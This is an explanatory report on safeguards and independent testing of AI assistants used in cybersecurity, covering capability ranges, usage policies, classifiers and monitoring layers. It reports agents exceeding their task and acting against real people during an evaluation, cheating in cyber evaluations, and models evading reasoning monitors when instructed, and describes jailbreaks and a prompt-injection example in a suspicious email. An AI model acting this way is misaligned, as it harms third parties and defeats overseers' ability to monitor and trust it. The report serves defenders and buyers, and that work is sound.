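# Safeguards and independent testing for conversational AI in cybersecurity work

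## What AI assistants do in security work and how they can cause harm

Conversational AI assistants are programs that answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Security teams, which protect an organisation's computers and data, use them for much of their daily work. A developer might ask the assistant where an attacker could break a piece of source code (code review), or have it search a whole product or network for weaknesses (vulnerability finding). Analysts use it to examine logs, which record who connected to a computer and what ran on it, and to work out what a piece of malware, or hostile software, is meant to do. During incident response, when an intruder may already be inside, the team uses it to help work out what happened and what to shut off first. Organisations also hire penetration testers to break into their systems under a written agreement, and the testers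 use the assistant to plan and carry out the attempt.

Defenders already see some benefit from AI. In November 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited it with speeding up both the discovery and the repair of vulnerabilities. He cited the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose maintainers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, describes an exercise in which its engineers used such models to look for unsafe settings in their own cloud systems.

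These skills are dual use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use them. For example, someone who finds a flaw can fix it or exploit it. The software around the models is dual use too. On 24 November the NCSC warned that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks run with AI frameworks designed for red teaming (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers, with permission.

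### Models, agents and the filters around them

The model is the trained program at the centre of an AI assistant, which takes in text and produces text. If a user pastes in a morning's login records, it may point out that one account failed to sign in four hundred times before six o'clock. An agent is an AI system that can also take actions through tools, such as running commands. If asked to update an out-of-date software library, it opens the project, changes the version, runs the tests and reports what broke. The difference matters for safety because an agent may run a bad command before anyone has the chance to read and reject it, as they could with a model's bad advice.

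A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful use of an AI system, such as training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring, or access rules. One common filter is a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or responses and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful. It might allow a request to explain why a phishing email looks convincing, but block a request to write one in the name of a real bank. Developers can release a model with or without its classifiers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, without the classifiers it built into Fable 5, the generally available sibling. Buyers may therefore be unable to tell from a product's name alone which protections it includes.

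A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a system so that it gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Suppose a company runs a hacking exercise for trainees and sets up its assistant to withhold the answer key. A trainee who finds wording that makes the assistant reveal the key has jailbroken it.

In prompt injection, the assistant may follow instructions hidden in material it reads as if the user had given them. For example, an analyst might ask for a summary of a suspicious email that contains a line telling AI readers to mark it as safe. If the assistant follows that line, it reports that the email is safe, and the analyst, who did nothing wrong, may never find out that the summary was manipulated.

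### Misuse, misdirection and overreach

The trainee and the analyst need different protections. The trainee's case is a mild example of misuse, in which the user wants something the assistant should not give. Protections against misuse focus on the user and the request, and include refusals, classifiers, checks on who holds the account, and monitoring for patterns across many conversations.

Those checks do little to protect the analyst, whose account is in good order and whose request is innocent, because outside content misdirects the assistant. Security staff are unusually exposed to this because their job is to handle hostile files. It helps to treat anything the assistant reads as untrusted and to limit what it can do after reading it. An assistant that can only write summaries can at worst write a wrong one, but if it can also release emails from quarantine, the same hidden line can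 make it send the malicious email on to its target.

An agent can also exceed its task with no hostile person or text involved. For example, an agent asked to test one server might move on to a neighbouring one because that looks like the way to finish the job. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a real case, in which agents in one of AISI's own cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people. The relevant protections are limits on the agent's permissions and network connections, and monitoring by a person or a program while it runs, since vetting the user would not have helped in that case.

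Safeguards against misuse can also hinder legitimate defenders by blocking harmless requests, an error called a false positive. These errors happen easily in security work because a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing in the same words, and the assistant cannot see the contract that authorizes the tester. If the assistant refuses both, the criminal has alternatives. In the attacks it described in November, the NCSC pointed to cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's filters, and AISI estimated that leading models of this kind were only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A hospital's security team with one approved supplier lacks these alternatives, so a refusal may hinder the defender more than the attacker. How much more depends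 on how much capability attackers lose by using models a few months behind the frontier, and AISI's later results suggest that they lose a great deal.

### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off, while a safeguard test measures whether the safeguards hold against someone trying to bypass them. News coverage tends to confuse the two, and a buyer who does the same will misjudge a product.

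OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but on a set of requests that OpenAI chose. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how much an attacker could do with the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. That depends on how capable the model is, which only a capability test can measure. A capability test run with the safeguards off shows how much harm could result if the safeguards fail, but not how often they fail, so it can't predict what customers will get.

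AISI ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Besides the capability scores below, it found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. This one worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied.

### How far capabilities rose in 2026

AISI tests models in two main ways. The first is narrow tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The second is cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks where the model must chain many steps together and recover when one fails.

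No model succeeded at the hardest narrow tasks, which AISI grades "expert", before April 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a year later GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, well ahead of GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, and it is smaller than the gap between AISI's own two figures for Mythos Preview, which it had earlier scored at 73%. A difference of that size is not a good reason to choose one supplier over the other. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes it unclear what a solved task represents.

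The Last Ones is a cyber range in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, so both it and Mythos Preview can sometimes carry out the whole attack unaided. With three successes in ten attempts, the usual 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the results do not show which of the two models is better.

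The test network was an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test may also have understated what the model could do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and performance was still improving at the cap.

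By May the results had changed again. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones was now 3 of 10. Because the newer version of Mythos Preview kept the same product name, there is reason to ask exactly which version any test covered.

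The same publication tracks the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. It is hard to say by how much, because only six tasks in the test took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

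AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

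The headline figure of five hours comes from the single fastest run, which cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even the higher median cost is low compared with that of a team of human experts. The models received an objective but no method, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

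GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. The two models were released only a few months apart, yet Sol solved none of the tasks and the other solved all of them, though AISI allows that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. This gap is the best argument for restricting the newest models even when older or open ones are freely available, because an attacker with a slightly older model may be much less dangerous.

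Zero Energy still falls well short of a real, defended company network. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the scores do not describe the public product. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team or incident response, human or AI. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, so they began, in effect, as intruders who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test entry from outside and movement within the network separately next time. It also did not measure uplift, which is how much more attackers can do with a system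 than with the tools they already have.

The absence of defenders is probably the most important of these gaps. Attacking a watched network may depend on evasion, and an outside test found little improvement in that skill. When the security firm Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September, the model averaged 100% on Irregular's individual challenges in network attack and in vulnerability research, but only 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, whereas AISI recorded 11 solutions out of 11 on a range it calls hardened. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations built different targets and used the word "hardened" differently. The definition matters because OpenAI places a model in its top cyber risk tier, "Critical", if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on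 hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. AISI considers that its results support that rating for both Astra models.

Since September the NCSC has seen what it calls a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Earlier in the year, sceptics could fairly argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and yet its release brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group, noted this argument in its June review of the public evidence on the Mythos models. The recent attacks look little like Zero Energy. They exploit familiar weaknesses, faster and at lower cost, and are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, at least until someone builds a stealthier framework. The NCSC judges that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

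## Deciding which security requests to allow

Anyone who runs an AI assistant for security work needs a written use policy that sets out what the assistant should answer, what it should refuse, and why. The policy has to come before the safeguards because it defines what counts as an error. Nobody can count a filter's false positives, for example, until someone has decided which requests are harmless. Test results also depend on the policy. If a tester gets the assistant to write a program that attacks a practice server, one company may count that as a failure while another allows it.

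The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how developers test safeguards. They write some prompts that the model should refuse, some that call for a cautious or partial answer, and some that it should answer in full, then compare the replies with their own policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a policy compliance rate of 92.8% on difficult cyber conversations drawn from real use, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Because the set mixed legitimate requests with disallowed ones, the drop could mean that the newer model helped more attackers or turned away more defenders. The rate also depends on the policy, so the same answers would score differently under another one.

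A policy is also separate from the filter that enforces it. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reports that a request was blocked with an error message describing it as an apparent violation of the Usage Policy, but Anthropic granted Helton wider permissions for dual-use work a few days after Helton applied for them.

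### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of cyber request that it trains the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to tell apart.

Prohibited use includes ransomware, malware development and the sabotage of physical systems such as power or water. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block all of it because these activities help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal, or do very serious harm. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods of evading detection, but bans them because they can do great damage and often appear in real attacks. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier Anthropic page about other models, described prohibited use more narrowly, as activity with little or no legitimate defensive application.

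High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw) and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than an account should have). Security professionals do this work every day. Its legitimacy depends on who does it and with whose permission, and Fable 5 usually can't verify either. Anthropic therefore expected to block such requests until it had better ways to restrict them to people it could trust, so this boundary is provisional, unlike the ban on ransomware.

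Low-risk dual-use work is more often defensive than offensive. Examples are gathering public information about an organisation's systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it also blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin, the probably harmless requests it refuses so that fewer harmful ones get through.

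Benign uses include analyzing logs, installing patches and reverse engineering malware, which means working out what a hostile program does. Anthropic sees little or no chance of abuse in these uses and treats any block as a likely false positive.

The classifier has to categorize a request by what the user wants from the exchange, because the subject alone isn't enough. For example, working out what a piece of malware does is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but an analyst and a criminal might upload the same file.

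Anthropic also lists activities that these classifiers do not cover, including cheating in games and scams that involve no malware. Other classifiers handle some of them. A tester who gets Fable 5 to write a scam message may have found a real problem, but recording it as a failure of the cyber safeguards would be a mistake.

### Weighing attackers' gains against defenders' gains

Most of these boundaries depend on how much an answer would help attackers compared with defenders, given what each can already do. Finding vulnerabilities favors defenders by this measure, because they can't fix a flaw they don't know about, while an attacker who learns of one still has to turn it into an attack. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly, and notes that the US government takes a similar position.

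The case for allowing requests for exploits is weaker, because a defender can often repair a flaw without one, while a working exploit saves an attacker a difficult step. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating them automatically. Such restrictions also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that exploits which prove a flaw is genuine could speed up defensive work considerably, but it still reserves the more advanced forms of this work for users in its trusted access programme, which gives wider permissions to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

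Comparing what attackers and defenders gain is a matter of judgement, since neither company publishes a measurement of it. The comparison also depends on how quickly defenders can act. A report of a flaw helps a company that can patch its web service the same afternoon. It may do less for a hospital that has to wait months for a supplier to update a scanner, and meanwhile an attacker with the same report has the advantage. Two reviewers who accept the test could still disagree about a request because they have different defenders in mind.

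### Why the line for vulnerability finding moves

Anthropic aimed to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding in Fable 5, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. Refusing to look for a flaw that only Fable 5 can find may prevent attackers from learning about it. But if many models can find the flaw, attackers can find it too, so a refusal mainly delays the person trying to fix it.

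Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that finds it that month, when by assumption no other tool can, helps an attacker a great deal. A model that does the same today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Anthropic uses the example to grade the severity of jailbreaks, but the reasoning applies equally to deciding which requests to allow.

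Anthropic used this argument after someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It gave the same task to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. The report also included a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability, which every model tested could produce, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. It had an interest in that conclusion because it was putting Fable 5 back into service at the time, but outsiders can repeat the comparison.

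The rule is much harder to apply before the model answers, because a request to look for security flaws in a file looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a handful of experts would notice. A classifier that reads the response has more information, but it would still have to estimate what rival models could have found. A developer can avoid this difficulty by blocking more than the rule requires, but that also denies help to defenders with easy problems.

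The rule also gives every company that follows it a reason to allow more when a competitor makes a stronger model widely available. Since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a restriction of this kind might be justified for about half a year, though that can still be worth having. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company gave its strongest models first to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before similar models reached attackers.

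A policy whose baseline changes over time needs a date and a review schedule. Test results also need a date, because a response that counted as a serious failure in July may be permitted by December.

### The advice from OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council

OpenAI asked advisers from its Cyber Frontier Risk Council where its safeguards might hinder legitimate defenders. They recommended keeping many kinds of authorised vulnerability research available if the target is a system the user owns, open-source software or a lab environment, and the output is defensive. Examples of defensive output include a reproduction of a crash, a check that a patch works, or a rule for detecting an attack. The advisers thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified defenders, including the emergency teams that respond to security incidents. OpenAI says it is using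 this feedback to refine its boundaries, so the recommendations are not a list of what GPT-5.5 will do.

Anthropic's July rule and the council's advice can lead to opposite decisions. If a company wants to find a very subtle flaw in its own code, Anthropic's rule would block the request because other models could not find the flaw, while the council's advice would allow it. If a user wants to find an easy flaw in a stranger's server, Anthropic's rule on vulnerability finding gives little reason to refuse, but the request does not meet the council's conditions. The council's approach is easier for a customer to predict, since a security team knows which systems it owns but may not know what rival models can find.

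Open-source software is the weak point in the council's approach. Anyone can download it, and a flaw in a popular library affects every product that contains it. An attacker could study a private copy in a lab and ask only for a crash reproduction, which would meet both conditions and still provide a useful start. OpenAI partly addresses this by also considering scale. For GPT-5.5, it allows only users in its trusted access programme to conduct large-scale vulnerability research with agents or develop exploits that chain several flaws.

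By August Anthropic had built a product along similar lines, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to scan code that the customer owns and returns findings and suggested patches. Customers cannot prompt Mythos 5 directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves. But restricting the output doesn't remove the need to check who owns the code, because attackers can sometimes work out a flaw from the patch that repairs it, as Anthropic noted in July.

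### Sorting six requests

The table below uses Anthropic's July categories to sort six routine requests a security team might make. The placements are interpretations, since Anthropic did not classify these exact requests.

| Request | Category | What would change the decision | Would reasonable reviewers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for signs of a break-in in last night's login records | Benign | The user wants to delete entries from the records, which is prohibited | Unlikely |
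| Write a mock phishing email for staff training | Benign, as awareness training | The email delivers malware, which is prohibited, or goes to people outside the company | Yes |
| List every system our company exposes to the internet | Low-risk dual use | The company is neither the user's employer nor a client | Unlikely |
| Search our booking application's source code for vulnerabilities | Low-risk if other models could find the flaws, high-risk if they could not | The code belongs to another company | Yes |
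| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw on our test server is real | High-risk dual use | The developer has verified the team, or a crash reproduction would be enough | Yes |
| Alter this captured malware to see whether our antivirus still catches it | Prohibited | The team only wants to know what the malware does, which is benign | Yes |

One reviewer might treat the phishing email as routine training. Another might point out that a convincing mock email works as well as a real one, and allow only a template that names the team's own company. Anthropic also places deception without malware outside its cyber classifiers, so the request may fall under a different policy.

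A reviewer who follows the July rule can't be sure whether to allow the search of the booking application until it is over and the difficulty of the flaws is known. Under the council's advice, the reviewer would allow the search at once, because the company owns the code and wants to repair it.

Reviewers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the exploit request. The cautious reviewer sees that a criminal could make the same request and falsely claim that the target is a test server. The other reviewer thinks the team needs evidence to get the repair approved, and would offer a crash reproduction as a compromise. They differ on how much harm a false claim would do, which depends on the model's capabilities and on what else the attacker could use.

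Anthropic's July list rules out the malware request. A red team would object that real attackers alter their tools, so a test with unaltered malware may overstate how well the antivirus works. That objection is reasonable, but granting the request to everyone would also help malware authors improve their work.

An organisation can run this exercise on its own requests before it configures a filter. Two people sort the same sample separately and compare their answers. If they disagree about a request, the policy probably needs another sentence to cover it.

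### When the assistant cannot check permission

The main objection to basing a policy on authorisation is that text can't prove a user has permission. Several of these decisions depend on the word "our", which anyone can type. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that malicious intent is very difficult to detect in cyber requests, and suggests looking at other clues, such as who is asking and the kind of target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A policy that allowed penetration testing "with permission" could therefore allow it for anyone who claims to have permission.

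Anthropic's Fable blocks penetration testing for general users, even if they say they have a contract for it. This stops people who lie about having a contract, but it also blocks honest testers. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Anthropic supplies a response from the older Opus 4.8 instead. Opus models have their own cyber safeguards, so that response may also be a refusal.

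A developer can also collect proof outside the conversation. To join the Red Team tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The developer can then identify the organisation behind a request and withdraw its access if it lies. This doesn't prove that a contract covers a given request, because a verified tester could go beyond the agreed targets. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that applicants can fabricate credentials and that legitimate organisations can contain malicious insiders.

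Another option is to limit the targets and outputs, as the council suggested, so that a false claim is less useful. What a user writes is also sometimes good evidence against them. Anyone can claim permission, but few honest testers say they intend to harm someone, and Anthropic bars requests with stated malicious intent at every level of access.

The objection is strongest for a public product with millions of users the developer doesn't know. But a company that deploys an assistant for its own security team knows who its staff are and which servers it owns, so it can restrict the assistant to a list of approved targets without relying on what users claim.

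### How the lines have moved since July

The largest change to the general product came on 1 September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic kept the other blocks on dual-use work but allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, as it already did with Opus 5. The July rule might not have permitted this, because Anthropic considered Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its most capable released models for cyber work, and they could presumably find some flaws that other available models would miss.

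Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, keeps the division between Fable and the less restricted Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop probably reflects a more accurate classifier or a narrower safety margin rather than a change in policy. The number of blocks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it would also fall if users sent fewer risky requests.

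There is still a case for restricting searches for hard-to-find vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 flaws. Pogorelec also relays Anthropic's account of an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The July rule was meant to keep such discoveries from the general public. If Fable 5.2 retains September's permission to search source code, as seems likely, ordinary users may now be able to make some of them.

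In October, Anthropic expanded what verified teams may do. Its Red Team tier now covers penetration testing, exploit development and the development of offensive tools. The list of activities barred to everyone, which includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, is much shorter than July's prohibited category and omits malware development and evasion. The new list is partial, so a red team that wants to alter captured malware should ask first.

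OpenAI's April policy for GPT-5.5 is a poor guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model. Under that policy, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable malware deployment, credential theft or data theft. Astra's high refusal rate on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests doesn't show whether the policy has changed, because a model can get better at enforcing the same policy. A buyer should ask OpenAI for the policy that applies to the exact model and access level on offer, and check the six requests above against it.

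## Building layers that catch misuse

A use policy has no effect unless something enforces it. Developers could in principle keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data or trying to remove the knowledge afterwards, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains the problems with both methods. Much of that knowledge is dual use, so removing all of it would ruin the product for security teams, and a model can sometimes infer the missing material from what remains. Developers therefore leave most of the knowledge in place and add several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses, an approach security engineers call defense in depth.

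Suppose an honest penetration tester at a hospital asks an assistant to write an exploit to prove that a flaw on the hospital's test server is real. The request is high-risk dual use under Anthropic's July categories, and it may be subject to six layers of safeguards. This account relies mostly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and on Anthropic's documents about its Fable models. Newer releases may arrange the layers differently.

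### Refusal training

The developer builds this layer by training the model to refuse what the policy forbids. OpenAI also trained Astra on simulated agent tasks modelled on real security-related use, so that it would avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

The model reads the whole conversation, so it can take the tester's explanation into account, but it can't check whether the explanation is true. A determined attacker may also find wording that makes it comply. OpenAI runs its jailbreak evaluations on the model without the classifiers that customers' traffic passes through, so Astra's 91.5% refusal rate applies only to the model layer.

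Training a model to refuse more can also make it refuse more harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, the rate of safe responses to dual-use prompts rose from 91.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.0% with Astra, while the share of benign requests refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Under that setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally allow.

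### Checking the request

An input classifier reads what the user sends and can stop the model from answering. According to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on prohibited cyber exchanges and on attacks its automated red-teamers generated. Fable 5's input classifier would probably block the hospital's tester.

OpenAI uses two systems to catch misuse. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that assesses whether it is harmful. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an intention, so the fast check can be simple enough to run on everything. The tester's request is plainly about cybersecurity and would go to the slower model.

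A check on the request alone can't determine whether the answer will contain a working exploit or a general explanation. It must either block requests on suspicion, which hurts honest users, or leave the decision to a later layer.

### Monitoring internal signals and reasoning

As a model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. OpenAI trains classifiers to recognise patterns in these numbers that suggest harmful output is coming. If a classifier triggers while Astra is answering the tester, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes it after a short delay. OpenAI must retrain the classifiers for each model because the patterns differ. It uses the pausing system only for higher-risk cases.

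Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI does this with Astra to catch agents that exceed their users' instructions, which is a different problem from misuse. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while the agent works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. What it can do also depends on how a customer connects to the model. For some requests, it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. OpenAI says the monitoring takes a significant amount of computing power.

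This kind of monitoring works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testing a model under instructions to hide something doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted, but the results are still a good reason not to make this layer the main defence.

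### Checking the answer

An output classifier checks what the model has written. In OpenAI's system, the slower model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. This layer has the best evidence of harm because it can examine the text for a working exploit. But it has no more access to the hospital's authorisation than the earlier layers, and running a second capable model adds cost and delay.

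OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 suggest that the extra reading is worthwhile. OpenAI reports that persistent experts could get past the model's biology refusals, but the classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks they found.

### Acting against accounts and reviewing usage later

Some harm is visible only across many conversations that each look acceptable on their own. When an account passes a set risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it more closely, using automated review and sometimes human reviewers. It can then apply the stricter refusal boundary, restrict cyber capabilities, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. A tester who asks for exploits every working day could be flagged, because OpenAI treats repeated attempts at some kinds of exploit work as a warning sign. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable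 defensive work.

Account enforcement also depends on classifiers to detect misuse. If someone's requests never set off a monitor, the account may never reach the threshold for action. Shared accounts are a separate problem, because a ban would cut off every user. When a software company builds a product on OpenAI's model, thousands of people may send requests through one account. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can act against one person. An organisation that offers an assistant to many users should turn this on before any misuse occurs.

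The last layer is review after the event. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests. Reviewers can find false positives and notice patterns that no real-time filter was trained to recognise, but by then an attacker may already have used the exploit.

Later review makes customers' conversations less confidential, which matters to security teams because their conversations may describe flaws they haven't repaired yet. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the retained data, uses the data only for safety purposes, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

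### Why most flags fall on harmless conversations

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. In an invented example, 0.1% of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 malicious conversations and 19,980 innocent ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
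| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 22 is correct. If the developer suspended the account behind every flag, it would punish the users behind about 21 honest conversations for each malicious one. This is a strong argument for graduated account enforcement. A buyer also needs to know a vendor's false positive rate, not just its advertised 95% detection rate.

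A second check makes the flags much more accurate. Suppose a slower model rereads the 20,930 flagged conversations, clears 95% of the harmless ones and keeps 95% of the malicious ones. About 999 harmless and 903 malicious conversations remain, so nearly half the flags are now correct. However, the system now misses about 98 malicious conversations instead of 50.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successors

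Published research shows how low false positives can be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2025) describes two filters for an Anthropic model, one for requests and one for responses. The researchers wrote rules for which content to permit and forbid (the "constitution"), used a language model to generate training examples from those rules, and trained the filters on the examples. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a public challenge in February 2025, however, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

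*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system that judges each response in the context of the whole conversation. The system uses checks that use little compute, some of them on the model's activations, to decide which exchanges to examine more closely. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the hypothetical classifier above would flag about 500 harmless conversations instead of 19,980.

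Buyers shouldn't expect the same from a cyber filter. The research concentrated on weapons, especially chemical ones, which few ordinary users ask about in detail. A cyber classifier has to separate attackers from professionals who do similar work all day. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with extra coverage, and at launch they triggered in up to 5% of sessions. That is about a hundred times the research figure, though the two aren't directly comparable because the 5% counts sessions rather than requests and includes biology and other topics.

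### When two layers miss the same request

The number of layers alone is a poor measure of safety, though vendors often present it as one, because layers can miss the same requests. In another invented example, one layer misses 5% of malicious requests, a second misses 10%, and either can block a request by itself. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10% of what gets past the first, so together they miss 0.5%, or 5 in every 1,000. If the second layer misses everything the first misses, together they miss 5%, or 50 in every 1,000.

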